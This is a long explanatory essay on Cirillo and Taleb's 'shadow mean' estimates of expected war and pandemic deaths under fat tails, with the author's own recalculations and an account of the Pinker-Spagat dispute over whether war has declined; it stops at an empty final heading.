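# The shadow mean: Cirillo and Taleb's estimates of the risk of wars and pandemics

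## Why the average of past disasters can mislead

The shadow mean is an estimate of how many people a war or a pandemic kills on average, allowing for disasters larger than any in the historical record. Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician then at Delft University of Technology, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb of New York University's engineering school, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, set it out in two papers. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), published in *Physica A* in 2016, covers 565 armed conflicts of the last two thousand years. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), a comment for *Nature Physics* written during the first months of COVID-19, applies the same technique to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. In both papers, they claim that the plain average of past death tolls is well below the true average, because much of the true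 average comes from events so rare and so large that none has happened yet.

The "true" average is the average of the process that generates wars, and two thousand years of wars are only a sample of what that process can produce. The average of the historical record describes past wars, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how deadly the next one might be.

### A record with the disaster missing

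Suppose a type of event kills 1,000 people with probability 99.9 percent and one billion people with probability 0.1 percent. The true mean is 0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or about one million deaths per event, and the billion-death case accounts for nearly all of it. A record of 100 such events has a 0.999^100, or about 90 percent, chance of containing no billion-death event. The average is then exactly 1,000, a thousand times too low, and nothing in the record reveals the error because all 100 entries are identical. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, the record includes at least one billion-death event and the average is at least about ten times too high, at ten million or more, so no record of 100 events can give an average close to the true mean.

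The average becomes more reliable only slowly as data is added. A record of 1,000 events still has a 37 percent chance of containing no large one. A record of 10,000 events should contain about ten large ones, but its average will still often be off by 30 percent.

Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a plain-language chapter for a Nobel symposium on the causes of peace, call this a "small sample bias" and say that we should expect measured violence to fall below the true mean. Strictly, the sample average in the invented example is unbiased, because over all possible records the many that fall short and the few that overshoot balance exactly. But the typical record falls short, and historians have only one. Survival also affects which records people can study. The chapter points out that a nuclear war in 1960 would have prevented the discussion, so the histories in which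 people compute averages are disproportionately the ones in which the worst did not happen.

The actual war record has some of the same lopsidedness. The average toll in Cirillo and Taleb's list is 1,067,568 deaths, but the median is 40,000, and three quarters of the conflicts killed fewer than 182,000 people. The Second World War, with an estimated 73 million deaths, accounts for about 12 percent of the total. One more war that killed a billion people would raise the average for the whole two thousand years from 1.07 million to about 2.8 million.

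### Fat tails

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English polymath, gave this lopsidedness a mathematical form in 1948, and the statistical study of war sizes starts from his work. Using wars from 1820 to 1945, he argued that severity follows a power law, in which each doubling of the death toll makes wars rarer by the same factor. He fitted the law by eye. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) judges Richardson's methods not rigorous by modern standards and his data far less comprehensive than today's, but treats the pattern as a simple and testable model. If human heights followed such a law, Clauset explains, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people one by one would record short heights for a long time before reaching a giant who raised the average.

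A quantity X is fat-tailed if, for large x, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−1/ξ) = x^(−α)

The shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how fat the tail is. The tail exponent α is its inverse, 1/ξ, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. (Clauset's chapter also writes α, but for the exponent of the probability of a toll of exactly x, which is larger by one.)

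α determines how much rarer events become each time the size threshold doubles. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives a table of wealth in which one person in 250 has more than 2 million, one in 1,000 more than 4 million and one in 4,000 more than 8 million. Each doubling divides the number of people by four, which is 2 squared, so α is 2. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb's fits put ξ at about 1.5 and α at about two thirds, so each doubling of the death toll divides the number of wars by only about 1.6. A war that has already passed some very large toll therefore has about a 63 percent chance of ending at more than twice that toll. For thin-tailed quantities such as human height, extreme values become rare much faster. On the normal distribution, the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 740, and for six standard deviations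 it is about 1 in a billion.

The same exponent determines whether an unbounded fat-tailed quantity has a finite mean. The tail can be divided into bands of one to two million deaths, two to four million, four to eight million and so on. Each step up divides the number of events by 2^α but doubles the deaths per event, so it multiplies the band's contribution to the mean by 2^(1−α). If α is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite total; otherwise they never shrink, and the total has no limit. At α = 2/3, each band contributes about 26 percent more than the one below it. The same reasoning applies to the moment of order p, which is the average of X^p. Its multiplier is 2^(p−α), so the moment is finite only if α exceeds p, that is, if ξ is below 1/p. The first moment is the mean and the second determines the variance, so the variance is infinite when ξ is one half or more,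 and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

An infinite mean makes the sample average useless for inference, but the problem isn't visible in the average itself, because any finite list of numbers has a finite average. The law of large numbers justifies using the sample average as an estimate because the average approaches the mean as the sample grows. When the mean is infinite, the average instead drifts upward without limit, jumping with each new largest event, and its value at any time mostly reflects how long people have been keeping records.

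To check whether the pandemic data have a finite mean, Cirillo and Taleb divide the largest death toll by the sum of all death tolls so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as the record lengthens. It does not, and their war data show much the same pattern, most clearly once they rescale past deaths to today's world population. This suggests an infinite mean but does not prove it, because when α is only a little above 1, the mean is finite but the ratio falls so slowly that 72 epidemics could hardly reveal the decline.

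A finite mean is not much comfort in that region anyway. Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to steady the average of a one-sided fat-tailed quantity as well as 30 observations steady the average of a normal one:

| Tail exponent α | Shape parameter ξ | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | no fat tail | 30 |
| 1.75 | 0.57 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 737 |
| 1.375 | 0.73 | 8,632 |
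| 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.88 million |
| 1.125 | 0.89 | 186 trillion |
| 1 | 1 | no number suffices |

Every row but the last describes a quantity with a finite mean. The "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, has an exponent close to the 1.125 row, and Taleb notes that about 92 percent of observations from it fall below the true mean. He also splits the mean into a visible part, from values up to the largest one in the sample, and a hidden part, from values beyond it. For the simplest power law with α at 1.25, the hidden part is on average more than a third of the mean after 100 observations and still about 23 percent after 1,000.

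### Modelling the tail above a threshold

If averaging past events doesn't give a reliable mean, it may still be possible to estimate the shape of the tail and calculate the mean from that. Taleb calls this "plug-in" estimation. For the simplest power law, with minimum value L and exponent α above 1, the mean is αL/(α − 1). The exponent is much easier to estimate because every event in the tail helps to show how quickly larger events become rarer, whereas the sample average depends on whether the record happens to include a few extremely large events. Taleb simulated data with α at 1.2 and found that the plug-in method estimated the true mean far more reliably than the sample average did.

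The plug-in method assumes that the tail beyond the largest known event continues the pattern below it. This was true of the simulated data, which followed a power law all the way up, but no record can confirm it for real disasters. The estimated mean is also sensitive to small changes in α when α is close to 1. With L at 1, an α of 1.2 gives a mean of 6, and an α of 1.1 gives 11.

The tool for estimating the shape comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values. (Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes.) The analyst first picks a threshold u, a death toll above which an event counts as part of the tail, and then looks only at the excesses, meaning the amounts by which events exceed u. A theorem that Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 says that for a very wide class of distributions, and a high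 enough threshold, the excesses follow approximately one standard form, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u ≤ w | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the chance that an event already past the threshold exceeds it by no more than w. On the right, σ is a scale parameter that sets the size of a typical excess, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The theorem does for excesses roughly what the central limit theorem does for sums, because the result has a known form with two parameters to estimate, whatever the original distribution looked like. The analyst doesn't need to model small wars, and raising the threshold should change σ but not ξ.

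Choosing the threshold u takes judgement, because the approximation may fail if u is too low and few events remain if it is high. Analysts often plot the average excess over u against u itself. The plot is flat for an exponential tail and climbs in a straight line for a power law, so they look for the point where the straight climb begins. For war deaths as historians report them, Cirillo and Taleb chose a threshold of 25,000, which leaves 331 of the 565 conflicts in the tail. That is nearly 60 percent of the data, whereas most applications of the theory keep 5 percent or less. They take the good fit at such a low threshold as a sign that the whole distribution is fat-tailed. The low threshold also means that conflicts with tens of thousands of dead strongly influence a curve that matters mainly for wars with hundreds of millions of dead.

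After setting the threshold, they used maximum likelihood, which picks the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable, and found ξ = 1.50 and σ = 90,620. With these values, the formula gives a war that has passed 25,000 deaths about a 15 percent chance of passing one million and a 3 percent chance of passing ten million.

### An infinite mean under a finite ceiling

The fitted distribution has an infinite mean because its shape parameter, 1.50, is above 1. Rescaling past wars to today's population raises the parameter slightly, to 1.59. For pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb obtained 1.62, but with a standard error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for wars. They acknowledge that more data from the upper tail could bring the pandemic estimate below 1, which would make the mean finite, though they think the variance would still be infinite.

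No war can kill more people than exist, so war deaths have a ceiling, H, and their mean, variance and all other moments are finite. The fitted formula that gives an infinite mean ignores this ceiling. It gives a war that has passed 25,000 deaths about one chance in 2,400 of killing more than 7.2 billion people, the world's population in 2015. Cirillo and Taleb write that if the mean really were infinite, the annihilation of the species would be "just a matter of time" and statistics computed from the record would be meaningless.

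The data cannot show the ceiling because no recorded conflict has come close to it. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the deadliest conflict relative to population was the Three Kingdoms war in China, in the second and third centuries, which killed about 19 percent of the world's population. Up to tolls of that size, a power law with no limit is practically identical to one that bends down to a ceiling, H, of 7.2 billion deaths, and no test on the observed deaths can tell them apart. They differ only near H, but when ξ is above 1, the shape of the tail there determines whether the mean is finite and how large it is.

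The fitted tail implies an infinite mean, which cannot be right, while the plain average of past death tolls is finite but probably too low. Cutting the fitted curve off at the world's population would make the mean finite, but Taleb objects that the probability would then drop abruptly from a positive value just below that limit to zero above it. He and Cirillo instead transform the death tolls so that the upper limit becomes infinite, fit the tail to the transformed data, and convert the result back into deaths.

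## The dual distribution and the shadow mean of war deaths

The transformation replaces each death toll Y with a number Z that is almost the same as Y for every war on record but grows without limit as Y approaches the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the tail risk of violent conflict and its underestimation*, the first preprint of their war paper, used it on wars. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, set out the general version, for any fat-tailed quantity with a distant upper limit. With H for the ceiling and L for the threshold, it is:

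Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

A war exactly at the threshold has Y = L, so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero and Z is also L. As Y approaches H, the fraction shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls to minus infinity and Z goes to plus infinity. For tolls that are small next to H, Z is roughly Y + Y²/2H, so a war that kills 1 percent of humanity moves up by only half a percent. With H at 7.2 billion, the values are:

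| Share of humanity killed | Deaths (Y) | Transformed value (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72.4 million |
| 19% | 1.37 billion | 1.52 billion |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 90% | 6.5 billion | 16.6 billion |
| 99% | 7.1 billion | 33.2 billion |
| 100% | 7.2 billion | infinite |

The second row is the Three Kingdoms war, the deadliest on record as a share of humanity, and even there the change is only 11 percent. A tail fitted to Z is therefore nearly identical to a tail fitted to Y. But Z has no upper limit, so its distribution, called the dual distribution, can follow a generalized Pareto distribution at any size without assigning any probability to a war that kills more people than exist.

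### Converting the fit back into deaths

Solving the transformation for Y gives the way back:

Y = H − (H − L) e^(−(Z − L)/H)

Cirillo and Taleb don't use this picture, but suppose Z lethal blows fall at random among H people in a war. Some blows land on people who are already dead, and the share of people who survive is about e^(−Z/H). Nearly every blow kills someone new at first, but hardly any do once the death toll is close to H.

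To get the mean, write t for the excess of Z over L, measured in units of H, and k for ασ/H, where α is the tail exponent and σ the scale of the fit. The chance that the excess is larger than t is (1 + t/k)^(−α), straight from the generalized Pareto formula. The mean of Y is then:

E[Y] = L + (H − L) ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) (1 + t/k)^(−α) dt

Without the factor e^(−t), the integral would be infinite whenever α is 1 or less, which is the infinite mean of the last section. The factor comes from the ceiling, and it makes the integral finite for any α. Substituting s = t + k gives the closed form that Taleb and Cirillo print:

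E[Y] = L + (H − L) e^(ασ/H) (ασ/H)^α Γ(1 − α, ασ/H)

Here Γ(a, x) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of s^(a−1) e^(−s) from x to infinity. The result is the shadow mean, the average number of deaths per war among wars that pass the threshold L. It does not measure how often such wars happen.

When the ceiling H is much larger than σ, the shadow mean grows roughly as H^(1−α). With α near 0.63, doubling the ceiling raises the shadow mean by about 29 percent. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the ceiling from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, their estimate rose from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. They therefore consider the exact population figure unimportant as long as its order of magnitude is right.

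### Two thousand years of wars

Captain Mark Weisenborn compiled most of the data. The list has 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, usually with more than 3,000 deaths, counting both soldiers and civilians. It starts with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60–61 and ends with the war against Islamic State. Most of the numbers come from Phillips and Axelrod's *Encyclopedia of Wars* and from Necrometrics, a website that collects death tolls. Cirillo and Taleb also included some of history's bloodiest dictatorships, such as Stalin's, because earlier writers on the decline of war had counted them. They split conflicts longer than 25 years into shorter ones, so the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than 125 years, count as several events.

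Many of the tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the Second World War run from 48.5 to 85 million, and the list uses 73 million. For the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, the psychologist Steven Pinker used 36 million, but Cirillo and Taleb think it may have been 13 million. Rescaling multiplies each toll by the ratio of today's population to the population at the time, which magnifies such disagreements. The 36 million becomes about 430 million, and the 13 million about 155 million.

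Coverage is also uneven. Of the 565 conflicts, 504 took place after 1500, and the list includes no wars in the Americas or Australia before Europeans arrived. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the missing wars are mostly small, since historians are unlikely to have overlooked a war with a million dead.

Cirillo and Taleb ran three checks to see how much these problems matter. In the first, a jackknife, they made 100,000 versions of the data by randomly deleting up to 10 percent of the conflicts above the threshold. The shape parameter ξ stayed well above 1 in more than 99 percent of them, and it dropped below 1 only when the deletions fell mostly on the largest wars, such as the two world wars. In the second, a bootstrap, they drew 100,000 new samples from the list with replacement, so that some wars appeared more than once and others not at all. ξ was 1 or less in under half a percent of the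 samples. In the third, they gave each war a random toll between its low and high estimates, again 100,000 times, and ξ hardly changed.

These checks are good evidence that ξ is above 1 for this list of wars, but weaker evidence about errors that run in one direction. If chroniclers exaggerated most ancient tolls, for instance, every resampled version contains the same exaggeration, and drawing at random between the low and high estimates helps only if the low ones are low enough. Resampling also cannot add a war larger than any on the list, as Cirillo and Taleb point out. And even if ξ is clearly above 1, its value can still be too uncertain to determine the size of the shadow mean.

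### The published estimate

For rescaled deaths the threshold is 145,000, which they treat as comparable to 25,000 unrescaled deaths. Fitting the generalized Pareto distribution to Z above it, Cirillo and Taleb found ξ = 1.5915, with a standard error of 0.1268, and σ = 496,668. The fit passes a standard goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.37). When they skipped the transformation and fitted the rescaled deaths directly, they got 1.5868, a negligible difference. They then computed shadow means for six thresholds:

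| Threshold (rescaled deaths) | Shadow mean (millions) | Sample tail mean (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.8 | 12.8 | 2.88 |
| 100,000 | 36.8 | 15.2 | 2.43 |
| 145,000 | 36.9 | 17.7 | 2.08 |
| 300,000 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 1.95 |
| 500,000 | 56.5 | 28.8 | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 65.5 | 39.5 | 1.85 |

At Cirillo and Taleb's preferred threshold, the estimated average death toll of a war is about twice the average in the historical record. The standard deviation computed the same way is 308 million deaths, three times that of the sample.

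The claim used to be bigger. The abstract of the March 2015 preprint put the true mean at "at least three times" the sample mean, based on an earlier fit with ξ near 1.87 and ratios between 3.3 and 3.8. By the later version ξ had come down to about 1.59 and the claim to at least 1.5 times. Taleb's 2020 book reprints the older text with the older claim, so anyone quoting a factor of three is probably quoting numbers that the authors had already revised. (The book does warn that the ratio is only a general guideline.)

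The highest ratio in the later table, 2.88, also looks too high. To three decimal places, the first three shadow means are 36.790, 36.840 and 36.885 million, so they rise by exactly as much as the threshold does. The formula gives this result if L changes and σ stays fixed, but σ should change with the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 145,000 to 50,000 adds many smaller wars, which should lower the shadow mean as they lower the sample mean. The two sample means imply that about 72 percent of the wars above 50,000 are also above 145,000. Including the other 28 percent in the average would lower the shadow mean to about 26.5 million and the ratio to 2.08.

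### Recalculating the shadow mean

The formula is simple enough to check, and the results in the rest of this section that carry no attribution are new arithmetic from the published parameters. With ξ = 1.5915, α is 0.628. Putting this, σ = 496,668, L = 145,000 and H = 7.2 billion into the formula gives:

- ασ/H ≈ 0.0000433
- (ασ/H)^α ≈ 0.001814
- Γ(1 − α, ασ/H) ≈ 2.328
- E[Y] ≈ 30.5 million

The published figure is 36.9 million, and Cirillo and Taleb do not explain the gap. Rounding is the likely cause. With α set to 0.6 instead of 0.628, and the σ of 497,436 from the fit without the transformation, the formula gives 36.885 million, which matches the table to every printed digit. The same inputs with a ceiling of 9 billion reproduce their 40.384 million. If so, the sample mean at the preferred threshold is too low by a factor of about 1.7, not 2.08.

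A change of 0.028 in α moved the answer by 6 million deaths, and the statistical uncertainty in α is larger than that. Their table gives no margin of error for the shadow mean. Holding σ fixed and moving ξ two standard errors either way gives:

| ξ | α | Shadow mean (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.338 | 0.747 | 15 |
| 1.592 | 0.628 | 30.5 |
| 1.845 | 0.542 | 55 |

The range includes the sample tail mean of 17.7 million, but most of it is higher. For the two means to be equal, ξ would have to be about 1.4, roughly one and a half standard errors below the estimate. So the fit favours a shadow mean above the sample mean but doesn't rule out that they are equal. The range is rough because it ignores the uncertainty in σ and the tendency of the estimates of ξ and σ to move in opposite directions. The shadow mean also depends on the period chosen. For wars since 1500, Cirillo and Taleb report a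 ξ of 1.4653 on rescaled deaths, which would give a shadow mean of about 22 million if σ stayed the same.

All these figures are in rescaled deaths, and they describe future wars only if a war today would kill the same share of humanity as its historical counterpart did. For unrescaled tolls above 25,000 deaths, the published parameters give a shadow mean of about 7.7 million and a sample tail mean of about 1.8 million. The ratio between the two means is larger than with rescaled deaths, but the shadow mean is only a quarter as large. Cirillo and Taleb report that the sample mean of the unrescaled data is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 7.5.

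About 63 percent of the shadow mean of 30.5 million comes from wars that kill more than 19 percent of humanity, which is a larger share of humanity than any war on record has killed. According to the fit, about one in 200 wars above the threshold is that large. Smaller wars contribute about 11 million to the mean, which is less than the sample tail mean, so the entire excess over the historical average depends on wars larger than any that has occurred.

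### How the tail bends near the ceiling

Since so much of the estimate comes from wars that kill a large part of humanity, it matters how the tail behaves there. Taleb and Cirillo describe two other ways of capping a fitted power law. One is to cut it off at H and scale up everything below, so that the probabilities again add to one. The other is to keep the curve as it is and pile all the probability beyond H onto H itself, which turns every impossibly large war into one that kills everybody. With the same war parameters, the three methods give:

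| Treatment of the tail | Mean above 145,000 deaths (millions) | Ratio to sample tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off at H and scale up the rest | 21.4 | 1.2 |
| Smooth taper (dual distribution) | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Pile the excess at H | 34.4 | 1.9 |

The fitted distribution puts about 0.18 percent of wars above the ceiling H of 7.2 billion deaths. Cutting the distribution off at H spreads that probability over all the other wars, most of them small, so the mean falls. Placing the probability at H instead gives a 0.18 percent chance of 7.2 billion deaths, which alone adds 13 million to the mean. The smooth taper gives a mean between these two because it moves the largest wars below H but leaves many of them in the billions.

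With the war parameters, cutting off the tail gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method, although they say it gives a higher one, especially when α is below 1. Taleb's own book also reports a lower truncated mean for rescaled wars above 10,000 deaths, 18.8 million compared with 31 million from their method.

Their case for the smooth taper is mainly mathematical. A hard cut leaves an abrupt drop at H, which they call a "cliff", and they argue that measures of risk become unstable around it. They compare their approach to option pricing, where the standard model keeps prices above zero by working with logarithms rather than by cutting off part of a normal curve. Their transformation also contains none of the parameters being estimated, so the ξ and σ that best fit Z also best fit Y, and the ordinary tools of extreme value theory apply.

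These are good reasons to find the method convenient, but they don't show how wars behave when most of humanity is dying, and neither does the historical record. A different smooth curve could fit the same data and give a different mean. One could argue for a gentle taper because the last survivors would be scattered and hard to reach, or for a pile-up of probability at H because a weapon able to kill six billion people could probably kill the rest. The choice between them is an assumption, and it changes the mean by millions of deaths.

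Cirillo and Taleb (2016) concede much of this in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, which studies banks' losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems and takes the value of the bank as the ceiling. They allow that the real tail could end abruptly, smoothly or somewhere in between. They use the smooth taper, although they think the pile-up is probably right for a bank, since a loss of 15 billion ruins a bank worth 10 billion just as a loss of 10 billion does.

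They also tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. They drew 1,000 values from a power law with α = 0.8, cut off sharply at 100 million, whose true mean is 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, and the shadow mean was 5,922. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the fitted α was 0.82, slightly too high. With the correct value of 0.8, the formula gives about 6,880, 16 percent above the true mean, because it assumes a smooth taper where the data had a sharp cutoff. Even so, the method did much better than the sample average, and in this case the shape of the taper mattered less than fitting a tail at all.

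Banking is the main use of the method outside wars and pandemics. An earlier study had fitted tails to 47,000 losses at 89 banks, and several of those tails had infinite means. Cirillo and Taleb took these tails, set a ceiling of 100 billion on losses, and obtained a finite average for the worst 1 percent of losses in four of the study's eight lines of business. For trading and sales, this average was almost nine times the median-based figure that the earlier study had used instead.

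## Does the long peace show that war has declined?

Cirillo and Taleb directed their war paper mainly against Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence of nearly every kind has fallen. In the preface, quoted in Michael Spagat's *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017), Pinker writes that "violence has declined over large stretches of time" and that ours may be "the most peaceable era in our species' existence". He adds that the decline has not been smooth and may not continue. Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, has criticised Cirillo and Taleb several times. In a review of a later book against Pinker, he says Pinker describes a decline in war that is jagged, reversible and mostly post-1945.

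The dispute mixes up three claims. The first is that fewer people have died in war since 1945 than before, which we can check by counting deaths. The second is that a big war is now less likely to start in any given year. The third is that the expected death toll (the expected number of wars multiplied by the average deaths per war) has fallen.

Annual battle deaths fell unevenly after the Second World War, and Spagat points out that the fall looks much steeper if the series includes the two world wars. He compares the postwar years to a bad sports team's four-game winning streak, which is real whether or not the team has improved.

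The shadow mean estimates only the expected death toll. It pools two thousand years of wars into one average, so it can't show whether something changed in 1945. Cirillo and Taleb's case against a decline therefore depends mostly on a separate argument about how often large wars happen.

### The argument from waiting times

In 1858 the English historian H. T. Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining, citing a recent peace of nearly forty years. Cirillo and Taleb note that he was more or less right for another five decades, but that the century after he wrote was the most murderous in history. They think Pinker is making the same mistake.

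Cirillo and Taleb's first premise is that large wars occur at random, at a constant average rate (a homogeneous Poisson process). The chance of a large war next year would then not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. They tested this premise on wars since 1500, because older records are too incomplete. The times between wars with more than 25,000 deaths roughly followed the exponential distribution that a constant rate implies, and the length of one gap did not help to predict the next. They also divided the period into intervals and could not reject the hypothesis that a war was equally likely to fall in each.

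The second premise is that the largest wars are far apart. Wars with more than 5 million deaths come on average 93 years apart, or 35 years apart in rescaled deaths. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that sixty years without such a war are "highly insufficient" to show that the probability has fallen. They don't calculate how likely a sixty-year gap is, but it follows from their averages. At a constant rate, the chance of no war in t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the average gap:

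| Deaths above | Average gap, raw (years) | Chance of 60 quiet years | Average gap, rescaled (years) | Chance of 60 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 93 | 52% | 35 | 18% |
| 10 million | 133 | 64% | 52 | 32% |
| 20 million | 247 | 78% | 73 | 44% |
| 50 million | 346 | 84% | 104 | 56% |

None of these gaps would be surprising if the rate of war had not changed. Taleb suggests waiting three times the average gap before claiming a decline, because at a constant rate the chance of a gap that long is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. He puts the wait at 300 years for wars like the two world wars. For wars with more than 5 million deaths, the wait counted from 1945 would end in about 2050 using rescaled figures and in about 2224 using raw ones.

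The percentages are rough, though, because the largest wars do not fit a constant rate very well. With a constant rate, the gaps between wars would be exponential, and their average distance from the mean would be about 74 percent of the mean, or 68 years for a mean of 93. Cirillo and Taleb report 114 years. So the wars above 5 million deaths bunch together more than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because recent centuries have better records and larger populations. If so, the modern average gap is shorter than 93 years, and the quiet since 1945 is more surprising than the table suggests.

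In the rescaled column, a war in 1965 needed only about 2.3 million deaths to count as 5 million today. High estimates for the Vietnam War exceed that, so the rescaled figures may not show sixty years without a war of that size.

Cirillo and Taleb's own evidence also contains some tension. Their symposium chapter plots the number of conflicts since 1500 in twenty-year windows and describes it as clearly increasing. They suggest that better reporting may explain the increase. This is plausible, but the same reporting problem could then hide a real rise or fall.

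### What counts as one war

Any claim about the size or frequency of wars depends on where one war ends and the next begins. Pinker treats the Mongol invasions as a single event. Cirillo and Taleb say that historians divide them into 12 to 55 conflicts, and divide wars more finely in regions they know better. They suggest that a Mongol counterpart of Pinker might have combined everything from the Franco-Prussian War to the Second World War into one "Northern European" war. By their figures, the two world wars alone would account for about 88 million deaths in that war.

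Bundling separate conflicts into one war makes medieval wars look larger than modern ones and so exaggerates the decline. Cirillo and Taleb concede that their own 25-year limit on a single conflict is arbitrary, and ask why it should not be 17. Bundling is a good objection to comparing the sizes of named wars, but a poor one to comparing death rates over long periods, because it doesn't change how many people died in a given century.

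Pinker divides war deaths by world population, which makes past wars look larger next to modern ones. Cirillo and Taleb also rescale deaths so that their results can be compared with his, but they side with the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked why we should be content with a relative decrease. Epstein wrote that, by Pinker's logic, two million war deaths in 2050 would be satisfactory if the world then had nine billion people.

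Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, objects to dividing war deaths by world population. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, he argues that this assumes everyone contributes equally to violence everywhere, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much in the last 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars have not changed.

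I would not read this as a reason to reject rescaling altogether.

The death rate is the right measure of a person's chance of dying in war, but raw death tolls are the better test of whether the process that generates wars has changed, unless someone can show that wars naturally grow with world population.

### Fewer wars, worse wars

Pinker's main reply, *Fooled by Belligerence*, dates from 2012 and answers an earlier essay by Taleb, "The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion", not the 2016 paper. Pinker says that Taleb misread the book. The long peace, a term Pinker takes from the historian John Gaddis, covers only wars among great powers and developed states since 1945, and he calls it "a fact about the past", not a forecast. He also says that the book discusses fat tails at length and never claims that the average size of wars has fallen.

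He does think the fact needs an explanation, and he considers luck an unlikely one. Wars between developed states fell suddenly to almost zero. Conquest of territory nearly vanished as an aim or outcome of war, conscription and military spending as a share of GDP fell, and developed states stopped planning wars against each other. He denies that anyone picked out these changes afterwards to explain a lucky streak, because scholars had noticed many of them decades earlier. Some of this evidence has weakened since 2012. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a war of conquest by a great power, although it has not become a direct war between great powers.

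Pinker also argues that war can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive. He thinks it is then meaningless to ask whether the world is "safer" overall, and he agrees with Taleb that no single number can summarise the expected damage of future wars. (The shadow mean, three years later, was an attempt at part of such a number.)

Cirillo and Taleb call this kind of position incoherent. They argue that because extreme events dominate the mean, anyone uncertain about the extremes is also uncertain about the mean. They compare Pinker's view to calling someone extremely virtuous except when committing a school shooting.

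Cirillo and Taleb are right about the expected death toll. In the rescaled fit, only about one large war in 200 is deadlier than any on record, but these wars account for about 63 percent of the shadow mean. If all smaller wars stopped and these stayed as frequent, the number of large wars would fall by about 99.5 percent, but the expected toll would fall by only about 37 percent. Pinker's position is still coherent, because he claims a decline only in the frequency of wars, not in their expected toll.

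### Testing for a change in 1945

Spagat made his first criticism in Sense about Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015). He objects that Cirillo and Taleb assume one process has generated wars from the time of Roman infantry formations to that of nuclear weapons, and then accept only the slow accumulation of wars as evidence against this assumption. They deny assuming a single process, since wars in different centuries have different causes. But they fit one distribution to all the tolls, which treats them as if they came from one source.

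Spagat says that if the rate of huge wars fell in 1945 from one per 100 years to one per 500, it would take centuries to detect the change from the wars alone. The arithmetic supports him. Seventy years without a huge war have a 50 percent chance at the old rate and an 87 percent chance at the new one, so they favour the new rate by less than two to one. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 375 such years. Cirillo and Taleb make the same point, but Spagat draws the opposite lesson from it, which is that people should look at other evidence, such as the European Union or the decline of conscription.

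In his 2017 talk, Spagat accuses Cirillo and Taleb of a well-known fallacy, concluding that there is no trend because they fit a model without one and failed to reject it. He gives the example of a coin that lands heads 250 times in its first 500 flips and then, after something bends it, 35 times in the next 50. A test of all 550 flips does not detect the change, because a fair coin would stray at least this far from an even split about 40 percent of the time. For the last 50 flips alone, that probability is less than 1 percent. He argues that to find out whether 1945 changed anything, you have to compare the periods before and after it, which Cirillo and Taleb do not do in their paper.

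Cirillo and Taleb are inconsistent about what they claim. In places they say only that the data favour neither side and "we cannot say". Elsewhere in the same chapter they ask whether there is any trend and answer "no", adding that humanity seems as belligerent as always. Spagat's objection defeats the second claim but not the first. When Spagat called a third world war possible but "extremely unlikely" in *Ask a Statistician*, a column in the magazine *Significance*, they responded with *What are the chances of war?* (2016). In the version in his book, Taleb is cautious, saying that he and Cirillo are making neither optimistic nor pessimistic declarations.

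Spagat also complained in 2017 that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data, which made the results hard to check. In their paper, however, they say they had posted data on social networks for scrutiny, and they thank people there.

Taleb ran one test of the years after 1945. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, he fits a straight line to the rescaled death tolls of about 206 conflicts, starting with the Second World War at 227 million. The line falls by 156,000 deaths per conflict. He then simulates 100,000 histories that start with the same war and continue with random draws from an unchanging fat-tailed distribution. Their average slope is −28,396, with a standard deviation of 404,120, so the observed slope is only about 0.3 standard deviations from the average expected by chance.

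This partly answers Spagat because it directly covers the period in dispute, but the test is too weak to count as evidence against a decline. Even if no conflict after the Second World War had killed anyone, the fitted slope would have been about −32,000 per conflict, almost exactly the average of the simulations, so the test would not have detected a complete end to war deaths.

### Interstate wars since 1823

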